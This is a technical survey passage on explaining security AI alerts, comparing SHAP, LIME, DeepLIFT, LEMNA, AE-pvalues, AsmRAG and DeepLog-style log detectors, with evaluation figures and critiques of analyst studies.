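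Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of features. With 40 features there are more than a trillion sets, so in practice SHAP estimates the values.

Kalakoti and colleagues also tried two methods that use a neural network's internal calculations. Integrated Gradients moves the input gradually from a baseline to its actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and traces the difference back to the features.

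### Measuring the quality of an explanation

The researchers scored the explanations of 2,000 test alerts on four criteria. Faithfulness is their term for fidelity, robustness means that similar alerts get similar explanations, complexity concerns how many features an explanation gives weight to, and reliability means agreement with the SOC's analysts. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | What it tests | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
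|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Replace random sets of features with baseline values: do the sets with higher scores change the output more? | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | Add features in order of importance: does the output move consistently? | 60% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | The largest change in the explanation between an alert and its near neighbours with the same verdict | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.0008 |
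| Complexity (lower is better) | How widely the scores spread over the features | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| Relevance mass accuracy (higher is better) | The share of the total score that falls on five features the analysts named | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Relevance rank accuracy (higher is better) | The share of those five features that appear in the explanation's top five | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

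DeepLIFT scored best on every measure except complexity, where Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead. The faithfulness gap matters most because only the two faithfulness measures compare the explanation with the classifier's behaviour. All four methods can produce equally tidy bar charts, but the correlation for Integrated Gradients averaged 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so on many alerts its scores had no relation to the classifier's behaviour, or an inverse one.

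Sensitivity and complexity mean little on their own. A method that gave every alert the same explanation would have a perfect sensitivity of zero, and one that named a single feature at random would have a perfect complexity of zero. Complexity is an entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score, ignoring signs. If the logarithm is natural, LIME's 3.03 is equivalent to a score spread evenly over about 21 features, and DeepLIFT's 2.26 to one spread over nearly ten, which is still a lot to take in during triage.

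The relevance mass figures are close to useless because the formula divides by the sum of all the scores. Positive and negative scores cancel out, so this sum can come close to zero and make the ratio enormous. DeepLIFT's average of 0.78 has a standard deviation of 25. Relevance rank does not have this problem. On average, DeepLIFT put 3.4 of the analysts' five features in its top five, SHAP 2.4 and Integrated Gradients 1.7. Kalakoti and colleagues call the alignment "strong", which seems overstated for every method except DeepLIFT.

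TalTech's analysts listed five features: the rule's ID number, how often the rule fires per day, how common the rule is in the cluster, the group's overall similarity to others, and the outlier mark. The researchers treated this list as the right answer for every alert. This rewards explanations that match what analysts expect, whether or not the classifier used those features. If the classifier promoted an alert because of an unusual port, an accurate explanation would name the port and score lower. Three of the five features also come from the clustering program the SOC already used, so the analysts may partly have been describing a tool they knew.

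The paper is good evidence that the choice of explanation method matters for this classifier. It can't show whether any of the four methods would improve analysts' decisions, because it includes no trial in which analysts used the explanations to handle alerts.

### Why anomaly detectors are harder to explain

The TalTech classifier learned from labelled examples, so its explanations can at least show what important alerts have in common. An anomaly detector has no labelled examples to learn from, and a record can be abnormal in several ways at once.

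Many such detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train it on normal traffic, so that it rebuilds normal records well and tends to do badly on anything else. *Kitsune* (2018), which describes a network detector made of several autoencoders, measures the failure as the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

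Here xᵢ is the actual value of feature i, yᵢ is the rebuilt value and n is the number of features. The detector raises an alert when the error exceeds a threshold based on the errors seen in training.

An autoencoder rebuilds some features badly even when nothing is wrong, so listing the features with the largest errors can give a misleading explanation of an alert. For example, the error on a connection's duration might usually be about 0.30 and now be 0.32, while the error on its port is usually below 0.01 and is now 0.10. Duration would come first on the list even though the port is the unusual feature.

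Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Alerts raised by Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, dealt with this by comparing each error with the normal errors for the same feature. Their method, AE-pvalues, ranks features by p-value, which is the probability of an error at least that large in normal traffic. To test it, they altered one known feature in each record and checked how high each method ranked that feature. A perfect method would always rank it first. In slides for a 2024 talk, Lanvin and colleagues gave these results:

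| Method | Average rank of the altered feature | Average rank, allowing for correlated features | Time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE-pvalues | 1.39 | 1.02 | 1.9 milliseconds |
| Largest error | 1.49 | 1.07 | 1.0 millisecond |
| SHAP | 2.15 | 1.26 | 28 seconds |
| Random order | 7.80 | 1.85 | not given |

AE-pvalues came first, though listing the largest errors did nearly as well. The middle column allows for features that carry the same information, such as a web server's status code 200 and its status message "OK". Even a random order averages 1.85 on that scoring, so the differences between the non-random methods are less informative. SHAP was less accurate here and thousands of times slower. It took 28 seconds, longer than the 19 seconds analysts at NCSA could have given each alert.

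An altered field is also much easier to find than an attack. The slides include the explanation of a real detection, in which someone was guessing passwords on a login page. The top five features were, in order, the browser, the operating system, the status message, the status code and the request's position in a series on the same connection. The position is the most telling, since this was the 84th request, but it ranked last of the five. The status message and status code give the same information. A false alarm in the same dataset has an explanation that looks just as serious, with the port, the state of the connection and a count of 8.9 million incoming packets among its top five features. Neither list would let an analyst tell the attack from the false alarm.

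The explanations proved more useful in bulk, where a pattern across many of them revealed a labelling error that no single explanation would have shown. Lanvin and colleagues noticed that many apparent false alarms in CICIDS2017, a widely used test dataset, had odd connection states among their top features. They investigated and found a port scan (a search for open services on a machine) that the dataset's creators had failed to label as an attack.

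### SHAP and LIME in front of analysts

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed SHAP and LIME explanations to ten people who worked in or supported one Norwegian SOC. Eriksson and Grov knew of no earlier study that had tried this with analysts. *A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment* (Eriksson, 2022), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports that the participants were mostly experienced in security and new to AI. According to the consent form, Eriksson selected them because they knew him and understood network alerts, so they may have judged his material more kindly than strangers would have.

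Each participant compared two alerts about someone scanning a machine. One came from a Suricata rule that counts connection requests from a single source and fires at about 50 in a second. The other came from a neural network that Eriksson had trained on a public dataset. The second alert came with the three features that SHAP and LIME scored highest, and a short text stating how common each feature's value was in the training data.

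| Feature and value | SHAP score | Share of normal traffic with this value | Share of scans with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol: IPv6 with "no next header" | 0.18 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Time to live: 254 | 0.14 | 28% | 99.5% |
| TCP window: 0 | 0.09 | 28% | 50% |

Participants liked the explanations, and all ten responded well to the text. One said that the methods showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking". Participants generally rated the two alerts about equally for clarity and for saving time, but thought the machine-learning alert required more of the analyst. These ratings are impressions, since nobody measured how long participants took or whether they reached the right verdict.

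One participant pointed out that an analyst would have little idea whether a SHAP score of 0.18 is high or low. The handout made this harder to judge because it gave the sum of all the SHAP scores as 8.2. A contribution of 0.18 is substantial on the network's scale from 0 to 1, but it is about 2% of 8.2. Several participants would have preferred colours or graphs.

Many interviewees also wanted to know more about how the model worked in general. This changed the minds of Eriksson and Grov, who had assumed that only data scientists needed global explanations. The analysts who told Rastogi and colleagues that they ignored long explanations were talking about triage, whereas the Norwegians had no queue of alerts waiting during their interviews. Analysts may well want a general explanation once, when they first use a model, and then a much shorter one with each alert.

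The top-ranked feature shows that participants' approval is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. "No next header" means that nothing follows the IPv6 header, not even a TCP header, as Eriksson's notes for the participants explained. But the alert gave the protocol as TCP, and the third feature was a TCP setting. The counts also conflict. On the interview sheet, the value occurred in seven scans and no normal traffic, but according to the thesis's chapter on the experiment, it occurred in seven normal connections and no scans, and the example alert did not have it. Eriksson reports no objections, and participants particularly liked that the text pointed out a value never seen in normal traffic.

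The other two features are weak evidence. A time to live of 254 was about three and a half times as common in scans as in normal traffic, and a window of 0 was less than twice as common. Both ratios are far below the factor of 50 needed in the rare-event example. Time to live is a counter that typically starts at a standard value such as 64 or 255 and drops by one at each router, so a value of 254 may depend more on where the dataset's creators put the attacking machine than on the attack.

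### Correlated features and the choice of baseline

SHAP's substitutions can create impossible records when features depend on each other. If SHAP keeps a status code of 200 but takes the status message from another record, the model may have to score a reply that is both "200" and "Not Found". The model's output for such a reply is more or less arbitrary, but SHAP still includes it in the average. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani cite earlier work showing that assuming features are independent can produce misleading scores.

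The researchers compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, which uses logic instead of averages. VoTE-XAI starts with all the features of an alert and tries to discard them one by one. It drops a feature only if the remaining values still guarantee the same verdict, whatever value the dropped feature takes. The values left at the end are enough to produce the verdict, and none of them can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

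In the sign-in example, suppose the detector raises an alert at 0.50. VoTE-XAI's approach would explain the original detector's alert as "failed logins and new country", because neither is enough alone to raise it. For the altered detector, it could give just "failed logins", a difference that the Shapley values did not show.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani tried both methods on 268 correct alerts from three datasets of attacks on 5G mobile networks. VoTE-XAI's logical explanations were consistently shorter and varied less between alerts of the same type. The two methods often differed on which features mattered, though VoTE-XAI missed none of SHAP's top-ranked ones. However, VoTE-XAI works on models built from decision trees, not on neural networks like TalTech's, and it needs access to the model's internals, which vendors tend to keep secret. The main comparison also left out false alarms, which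 are most of what an analyst sees.

In one of the datasets, the features in the explanations included the time a connection started. A classifier that relies on start time may just have learned when the researchers ran their attacks. That would be useful for an engineer to know before deployment, but it would not help an analyst investigate an alert.

The choice of baseline matters just as much, and an analyst usually cannot see it. SHAP explains why an output differs from the outputs for the reference records, so different reference records give different explanations. Suppose the detector and the alert in the sign-in example stay the same, but the reference records all come from people who are travelling, so a new country is normal. The starting score is then 0.15 instead of 0.05, and SHAP attributes the entire rise of 0.70 to failed logins and none to the new country.

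One of the SHAP charts from TalTech has a starting value of 0.025, which Kalakoti and colleagues describe as the average of all predictions. In a test set with equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts, the average should be about 0.5, so the reference records were probably almost all irrelevant alerts. That may be a sensible choice, since it resembles a real queue, but it changes what the scores mean, and an analyst couldn't tell this from the chart.

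### Features that analysts cannot act on

Even a faithful score may be useless if the analyst does not understand the feature. In the TalTech study, one LIME explanation cited a "SignatureIDSimilarity" of at most 0.01. The analyst has to work out that this means hardly any other alerts in the comparison group came from the same rule, which is useful to know. Packet counts and window sizes are less helpful still, because they do not suggest whom to call or what to block. In its abstract, *CyberShapley*, a paper on explaining and prioritising alerts, likewise criticises methods that explain only in terms of a model's low-level inputs and leave analysts to interpret them.

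Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, try to automate that remaining work. Their framework, EXP-SEC, isolates the packets that probably caused the alert, scores groups of related features, which may overlap, and translates the scores into terms that security analysts use. It did better than xNIDS, which they consider the best existing framework, on measures designed for groups and overlaps, and about the same on conventional measures such as sparsity and stability. The translation step addresses what the Norwegian participants found difficult, but it can also introduce errors that measures of the scores alone would not detect, since a fluent sentence about an attack can be wrong even if the scores are right.

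Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can also mislead post-hoc explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, many of which look unlike real traffic, so that person could build the model to recognise such records and behave harmlessly on them, but differently on real traffic. Eriksson considered this a minor concern in the thesis because nobody had a reason to hide anything, but noted that analysts would have to trust the data scientist who built the model. Analysts who use a commercial detector would have to trust its vendor in the same way.

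## Explaining why a file was called malware

An analyst who doubts a malware alert about a program file can check it by reading the program's code, but this is slow. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) say in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that a detailed analysis of one file takes anywhere from hours to weeks, and that skilled experts may still disagree about the right label. An explanation of the alert is therefore most useful if it tells the analyst which part of the file to read.

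### Reasons that add up to the score

Some detectors need no separate explanation method. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, described a detector for Android apps that examines an app without running it. Drebin lists the permissions the app requests, the sensitive system functions it calls, the network addresses in its code and five other kinds of feature. The researchers' data contained about 545,000 different features, each of which an app either has or lacks. Training gives every feature a weight, which is positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points away. The score of an app x is the sum of the weights of its features:

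f(x) = Σ wₛ, for every feature s in x

Drebin raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and an app has three features, with invented weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Requests permission to send text messages | +0.9 |
| Reads the phone's identification number | +0.5 |
| Has a settings screen | −0.4 |
| Score | 1.0 |

The explanation consists of the same three numbers that produce the score, so it has perfect fidelity. An analyst can also work out what the score would be if one of the reasons turned out to be innocent. If this is a messaging app, which has to send texts, subtracting the 0.9 for sending texts leaves 0.1, far below the threshold. An analyst could not do this with the SHAP values in the sign-in example, because the effect of each feature depended on the other.

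Drebin shows the user only the largest positive weights, turned into sentences such as "App uses hardware feature camera". It would not mention the settings screen, so the user sees the evidence that the app is malware but not the evidence that it is benign.

Because Drebin adds up feature weights, it cannot represent that sending texts is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. Arp and colleagues would have preferred logical rules for such combinations, but these are hard to infer from data. Most of Drebin's false alarms were harmless apps that used text messages and read sensitive data. An analyst can also overestimate the evidence by counting related features in the list as independent reasons. For FakeInstaller, malware that secretly sends texts to expensive numbers, four of the five highest weights belong to features that concern text messaging.

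In a test with 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps, Drebin detected 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless apps. The average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so a 1% error rate means about four false alarms for every ten phones. The researchers suggested that the explanations would help users dismiss false alarms. They checked the explanations against what was known about four malware families, but did not test them with users. Drebin also often missed the Gappusin family, which does little except download other malware, and it gives no explanation for apps it doesn't flag.

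### Curved boundaries and neighbouring bytes

A neural network that reads a file's bytes has no such list of weights. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) developed *LEMNA* to explain networks of this kind. They tried it on a detector of malicious PDF documents and on a network that finds where each function begins in a compiled program. A function is a block of instructions that does one job, and finding where functions start is an early step in working out what an unknown program does.

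LIME fits a single weighted sum to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, so its explanation can be badly wrong when those outputs do not follow a straight line. Suppose the output falls steadily as a feature rises to 5 and then climbs at the same rate. A straight line fitted to points spread evenly around 5 is flat, which suggests that the feature has no effect, even though it strongly affects the output on both sides of 5.

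LIME also treats features as independent, although the meaning of a byte depends on its neighbours. Functions often begin with the bytes 55 89 e5, but an analyst can learn little from 89 alone.

LEMNA deals with the first problem by fitting several lines at once, a technique called mixture regression:

y = Σ πₖ(βₖx + εₖ), for k = 1 to K

K is the number of lines, βₖ holds the coefficients of line k, πₖ is that line's share in the mixture and εₖ is an error term. The fitting procedure assigns each altered copy to one of the lines, refits each line to the copies assigned to it, and repeats both steps until little changes. In the example, one line would fit the falling part and another the climbing part. LEMNA then picks the line that best matches the network around the input and ranks the features by that line's coefficients.

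For the second problem, LEMNA limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ. This constraint is called a fused lasso:

Σ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ S, for each line k

A small S forces neighbours to have similar coefficients, so the explanation picks out runs of bytes instead of scattered ones. Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001 for program bytes. They set it to 10,000 for the PDF features, which depend on each other much less, and this in effect removes the constraint.

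They first measured how closely each method's approximation matched the network's output, which is a probability. On function starts, LIME's typical error was between 0.15 and 0.18, and LEMNA's was between 0.01 and 0.02. On PDF files the gap was smaller, 0.118 against 0.026. They then tested whether the features that LEMNA ranked highest really determined the result. For one of the function-start networks, they took the top 25 of up to 200 bytes and made three changes:

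- When they blanked out those bytes, the network kept its original answer in only 5.8% of cases.
- When they copied the bytes into an input with the opposite label, the network gave the original answer in 93.9% of cases.
- When they kept the bytes and filled in the rest at random, it gave the original answer in 98.0% of cases.

On the PDF detector, LIME's choices did no better than features picked at random.

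The researchers also used LEMNA to repair the networks. It showed, for example, that one network predicted a new function after every "return" instruction, though compilers sometimes put that instruction in the middle of a function. The researchers then added training examples in which random values replaced the misleading features. Out of 3,000 files, the retrained PDF detector missed 10 malicious ones instead of 28 and raised 5 false alarms instead of 13. The new examples seem to have come from errors on those same 3,000 files, so the improvement on unfamiliar files may be smaller.

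### Six methods on four detectors

An independent comparison, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, was much less favourable to LEMNA. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four systems from earlier research. Drebin+ is a neural network that uses Drebin's features, Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, DAMD reads the raw instructions of Android apps, and VulDeePecker searches source code for security flaws.

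Three of the six explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, need only the network's outputs. The other three, Gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use its internal calculations. Gradients measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature. LRP divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input features.

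Warnecke and colleagues judged the methods on six criteria. The table gives averages over the four systems for the four criteria they measured numerically.

| Method | Accuracy: how slowly the score falls as the top features go (lower is better) | Sparsity: how few features stand out (higher is better) | Stability: overlap of top features between runs | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
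| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 35% | 0.2 seconds |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 29% | 180 seconds |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | 28% | 4.8 seconds |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.005 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 100% | 0.3 seconds |
| LRP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.05 seconds |

Integrated Gradients and LRP did best overall. LEMNA was less accurate than LIME on all four systems, including the PDF detector, where Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better than chance. Warnecke and colleagues used their own version of LEMNA, with three lines instead of six, which may explain part of the disagreement. Rankings also do not carry over reliably from one detector to another. Integrated Gradients was the most accurate method here, but at TalTech its scores had little relation to the classifier's behaviour.

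The explanations were least stable on DAMD. When the researchers explained the same app several times, the top 50 instructions overlapped by 4% for LIME and by less than 1% for SHAP. Two analysts who opened the same alert could see almost entirely different reasons for it.

The fifth criterion, completeness, is whether a method can explain every output. Methods that use only the detector's outputs need altered copies of an app that change the verdict. For 69% of the harmless apps in Drebin+, fewer than one copy in 20 changed it, so the explanation could be empty. An analyst who wants to know why a detector passed a suspicious app may therefore get no answer. None of the methods did well on the sixth criterion, resistance to deliberate manipulation.

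### Detectors that learned the wrong thing

Warnecke and colleagues found signs in all four datasets that features unrelated to security influenced the verdicts. These features, called artefacts, help a detector on its test data because of how the files were collected, and they may be useless elsewhere.

Mimicus+ gave weight to the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. Drebin+ treated the combination of a touchscreen, an icon in the app menu and internet access as a sign of a harmless app, though malicious apps often have all three. VulDeePecker relied on semicolons and brackets, which was not apparent from its accuracy of 91%.

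Other features were relevant but had too much influence. JavaScript, a programming language that PDF files can contain, appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the harmless ones, which makes it a sensible warning sign. But that ratio of about 15 to 1 is well short of the 50 to 1 needed in the rare-event example, so a detector that depends on JavaScript will flag many ordinary interactive forms.

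Finding an artefact takes someone who knows the field and looks at many explanations, and the feature's score must be large enough to notice. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) shows how SHAP can hide a feature when features overlap heavily, as they do in Windows programs. Compressing a program, for instance, changes its byte frequencies, apparent randomness and readable text at once. The paper proves that under one version of SHAP, a feature with m − 1 exact copies keeps only 1/m of its credit. With two copies, a score of 0.6 becomes three scores of 0.2.

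In one experiment, researchers added a duplicate of each of 20 features. The credit of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, while the detector performed as well as before. Some of this shift may be accurate, because a detector trained with the duplicates can use them in place of the originals. Even so, an engineer who checks only the top few features could miss an artefact whose credit is spread over several columns.

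### From highlighted code to behaviour

A reverse engineer, who works out what a compiled program does, needs more than a correct ranking. LRP and Integrated Gradients, applied to DAMD, highlighted the same sequence of instructions in every sample of the GoldDream malware family. But the instructions, such as "call a function", "fetch the result" and "compare with zero", occur in practically every app, so Warnecke and colleagues had to trace them to the function they belonged to. That function runs whenever a text message or phone call arrives, and it saves the details in a file that the malware later sends to an outside server.

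That last sentence is the useful explanation because it identifies a function and describes its behaviour, and a colleague can open the function to check the description. A heat map that colours each byte by importance gives at best a starting point for finding the function and its behaviour, and it can give too many starting points. In one GoldDream sample, LRP highlighted 14 instructions and LEMNA highlighted 2,048.

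Recent research has moved towards explanations at this level. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, represent a program as a graph of its instructions so that an explanation can point to particular parts of the code. *AsmRAG*, a system by Karbab (2026), goes further and adds a description in words. It works in four steps:

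1. Split the program into functions, and use a language model to convert each into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar numbers.
2. Discard common library code, and compare the remaining functions with a collection taken from known malicious and harmless programs.
3. Flag the program if more than 15% of its functions closely resemble malicious ones.
4. Choose the function that best represents the match, and have a language model describe what it has in common with its nearest known relative.

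In one example, the system flagged a disguised sample of the Ramnit malware family that a conventional detector had passed as harmless. The system's explanation highlighted a function that looks up parts of Windows by scrambled names while the program runs, and showed it beside a clearer version from a 2021 sample so that an analyst could compare the two.

Karbab measured how often explanations led to a specific place in the code. The rate was 97% for AsmRAG, 18% for heat maps and 4% for SHAP scores. The comparison favours AsmRAG because it works on functions from the start, while the SHAP scores described properties of the whole file. Still, the difference matters to analysts, who can inspect a function but get no specific place to look from a property such as "high entropy".

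### How often the descriptions are wrong

Karbab split 500 of AsmRAG's explanations into 2,148 separate claims. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked each claim against the code, and an experienced reverse engineer who rechecked 200 of them almost always agreed on which were unfounded. Overall, 2.6% of the claims had no support in the code. The rate depended heavily on the type of claim:

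| Type of claim | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as which constant the code uses | 1,084 | 0.5% |
| Structural, such as which system functions it calls | 617 | 2.0% |
| Behavioural, such as its role in an attack | 447 | 7.3% |

The error rate is highest for the claims that analysts are most likely to act on. Explanations contained about four claims on average, so up to one in ten may have included an unfounded claim. In a separate check against the malware's original source code, 11 of 527 claims named an algorithm or constant that was not there. Most of these 11 claims were too specific, such as those that gave a well-known name to a custom routine.

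All 500 files in the test were malicious, so it does not show how AsmRAG describes a harmless file that it has flagged by mistake. This matters because false alarms can outnumber correct detections when malware is rare. AsmRAG detected 95.8% of malware, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. At those rates, if one file in 1,000 were malicious, about 93% of the flagged files would be harmless, each with an explanation of its resemblance to malware. Karbab recommends running AsmRAG only on files that a faster detector has already flagged, which would lower that percentage.

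In similar work, language models have also reported details that were not in the code they examined. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested how well five models could find network addresses in deliberately obscured code. Gemini reported nonexistent addresses at a rate of 4.8%, compared with less than 0.25% for the Anthropic and ChatGPT models and zero for Grok and Cohere. A team that blocked an invented address could cut off an innocent service.

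A model that describes code well may still be poor at deciding whether a file is malicious. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on programs from 2025 that had been decompiled into approximate source code. The model missed 49 of 120 malicious programs and wrongly flagged 4 of 28 harmless ones. After extra training, it missed 19 and wrongly flagged 6. On samples from 2017, the model without extra training was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a conventional classifier. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 and may well narrow the gap.

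A security team could take the verdict from a conventional classifier and the description from a language model, but the description would not explain why the classifier reached its verdict. If the classifier had flagged a harmless program because of an artefact, the language model could still describe parts of the program as suspicious, since ordinary programs also encrypt data and contact servers. The analyst would see a verdict and a description that seemed to confirm each other, though neither was evidence for the other. AsmRAG connects the two more closely, because the function in its explanation is one of those that led to the verdict.

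It is less clear whether analysts can catch such mistakes. *TraceRAG* (2025), a paper on a system that writes reports about Android malware, includes feedback from specialists. Of 25 responses about confirmed malware, 14 said that the report had found the right functions and 4 said that it had missed important ones. In the other 7, the specialists were unsure, which suggests that the reports did not give them enough information to check the findings.

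For *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours as they analysed two programs built like security-competition puzzles. With help from a language model, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, to the level of the experts. The researchers also found harms. Raff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which security professionals did not benefit from generative AI, did not recognise its errors and performed no better than learners without it.

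Even a careful reader depends on the tools that translate the file. Raff and colleagues point out that one wrongly decoded byte can cause the instructions after it to be decoded wrongly too. A description can therefore match the translated code perfectly and still be wrong about the program, so an analyst needs a link to the original bytes as well as to the translation.

### Who should see the explanations

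Explanations could help attackers as well as defenders. Guo and colleagues answer this objection by comparing LEMNA to fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to find its faults. Attackers use these tools too, but software makers have benefited greatly from them because they can fix the faults before release. The comparison is a good argument for giving explanations to people who can repair a detector, but a weaker one for showing them to everyone.

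The quality of an explanation also depends on access to the network's internals. Warnecke and colleagues note that developers usually have this access, while customers of a remote service and outside auditors often do not. If a vendor keeps the internals secret, its customers can use only the methods that did worst in the comparison. The vendor could run a better method itself and share the results, but its customers would have to trust it to do so honestly.

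Explanations of the detector are also more sensitive than explanations of the file. Malware writers already know what their programs' functions do, so an analyst's description of those functions reveals little to them. A vendor could therefore show every customer the suspicious function and the evidence for its behaviour, but restrict the detector's feature weights to its developers and independent auditors, who need them to find artefacts.

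## Explaining unusual sequences in logs

An intruder who signs in with a stolen password may leave no malicious file, only log entries that each look ordinary. The order of the entries can still reveal the intrusion, so some anomaly detectors look for unusual sequences. Alerts from these detectors are hard to explain because often no single entry is suspicious.

### From log lines to events

Most of the text in a log is repetition. A program prints the same sentence thousands of times with different names and numbers in it. Log parsing separates the fixed wording, called the template, from the details, called parameters. Du, Li and colleagues (2017), in *DeepLog*, give three lines from OpenStack, a program that manages virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical ones):

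| Log line | Template | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of file1 complete | Deletion of * complete | file1 |
| Took 0.61 seconds to deallocate network | Took * seconds to deallocate network | 0.61 |
| VM Stopped (Lifecycle Event) | VM Stopped (Lifecycle Event) | none |

Each template counts as one type of event, so the log becomes a sequence of events. A neural network can learn from this sequence much as it would from the words in a sentence.

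Parsing discards information, though. A detector that receives only templates cannot distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting evidence. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, the loss can include crucial details. To limit this loss, DeepLog, the detector that Du and colleagues built, keeps each entry's parameters and the time since the previous entry, and uses a separate model for each template to predict these values. When the researchers slowed the network while OpenStack was creating virtual machines, these models flagged unusually large values in the entry "Took * seconds to build instance".

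### Predicting the next event

The main part of DeepLog is an LSTM, the type of network that the TalTech researchers used, and it is trained on logs from normal operation. It uses the last few events, ten by default, to estimate how likely each template is to come next. DeepLog then ranks the templates by probability and raises an alert if the next event's template is not among the top few.

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a program has just tried to connect to another machine. There are four candidates for the next event, and the cut-off is two.

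| Next event | Probability | Result if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Connected to * | 0.55 | Normal |
| Waiting for * to respond | 0.35 | Normal |
| Connection to * refused | 0.09 | Alert |
| Security log erased | 0.01 | Alert |

A refused connection and an erased security log produce the same alert because the cut-off depends only on an event's rank. If the three most likely events had probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, and the refused connection ranked third, it would still raise an alert despite being almost as likely as the two events above it.

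The cut-off greatly affects how many normal entries DeepLog flags. Du and colleagues tested it on 11.2 million entries from HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines. DeepLog's first guess was correct for 88.9% of the normal entries, one of its first two for 96.1%, and one of its first five for 99.8%. A cut-off of two would have flagged more than 400,000 normal entries. Their default cut-off was nine, although the HDFS log has only 29 templates.

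With that setting, DeepLog raised 833 false alarms on 553,366 normal sessions and missed 619 of 15,200 abnormal ones. Each session consists of the log entries about one block of data. A much simpler method, which only counted how often each event had followed the one before it, did almost as well, with 1,360 false alarms and 739 misses. HDFS is an easy test because its sessions are very similar. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the number of sessions as 575,061, but there are only 589 different sets of counts when the events of each type are counted in every session. The anomalies in HDFS are failures, such as errors in writing data, rather than attacks.

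### Why "unexpected" is not yet a reason

DeepLog also gives the user a diagram of the normal order of events, built from the training logs, to show where the sequence went wrong. In one example, OpenStack had just destroyed a virtual machine, and the next event should have been "Deleting instance files". Instead, the log contained an error message from libvirt, the software that controls the virtual machines. The diagram shows that the fault occurred during the clean-up, between destroying the machine and deleting its files.

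An engineer could work from that mainly because the unexpected entry was an error message. If it had been an ordinary sign-in, the analyst would learn which event DeepLog had predicted and which one occurred, but not what caused the difference. The cause could be an intruder, a new employee, a software update or a colleague working late. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), another survey, describes this as a general limit of detectors trained without labels, which cannot tell new harmless events from new threats.

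DeepLog can still find attacks. On firewall and intrusion-detection logs from a 2011 public challenge, it detected five of six suspicious activities, including three port scans. It missed the first appearance of an undocumented computer on the network. Its only false alarm was triggered by a harmless message that suddenly appeared many times in a row.

### Judging similar sequences once

Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues (2022), in *DeepCASE*, added what DeepLog lacks, an analyst's judgement of what each kind of sequence means. Their system, also called DeepCASE, takes events that other security tools have already reported instead of raw log lines. It works in six steps:

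1. Take an event, together with up to ten events reported on the same machine during the previous day.
2. Train a neural network to predict the event from the earlier ones. The event has already happened, so nobody needs the prediction. But to make it, the network has to give each earlier event an attention weight, and events with larger weights affect the prediction more. The weights add up to 1.
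3. If the network gives the actual event too low a probability, keep the network fixed and adjust the weights to make that event as likely as possible. If the probability is still below 0.2, send the sequence to an analyst.
4. Add up the weights for each type of event, and group sequences with similar totals.
5. Have an analyst read a sample of ten sequences from each group and give the group a risk level. A cautious analyst uses the highest level found in the sample.
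6. Give new sequences the risk level of the group they match, and send those that match no group to an analyst.

Step 4 measures the distance between two sequences as d(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|, where xᵢ and yᵢ are their total weights for event type i. Suppose one sequence has 0.90 of its weight on event A and 0.10 on event B, and another has 0.86 and 0.14. The distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is within DeepCASE's limit of 0.1 for neighbours. A third sequence with 0.80 and 0.20 would be 0.20 from the first, too far to be its neighbour.

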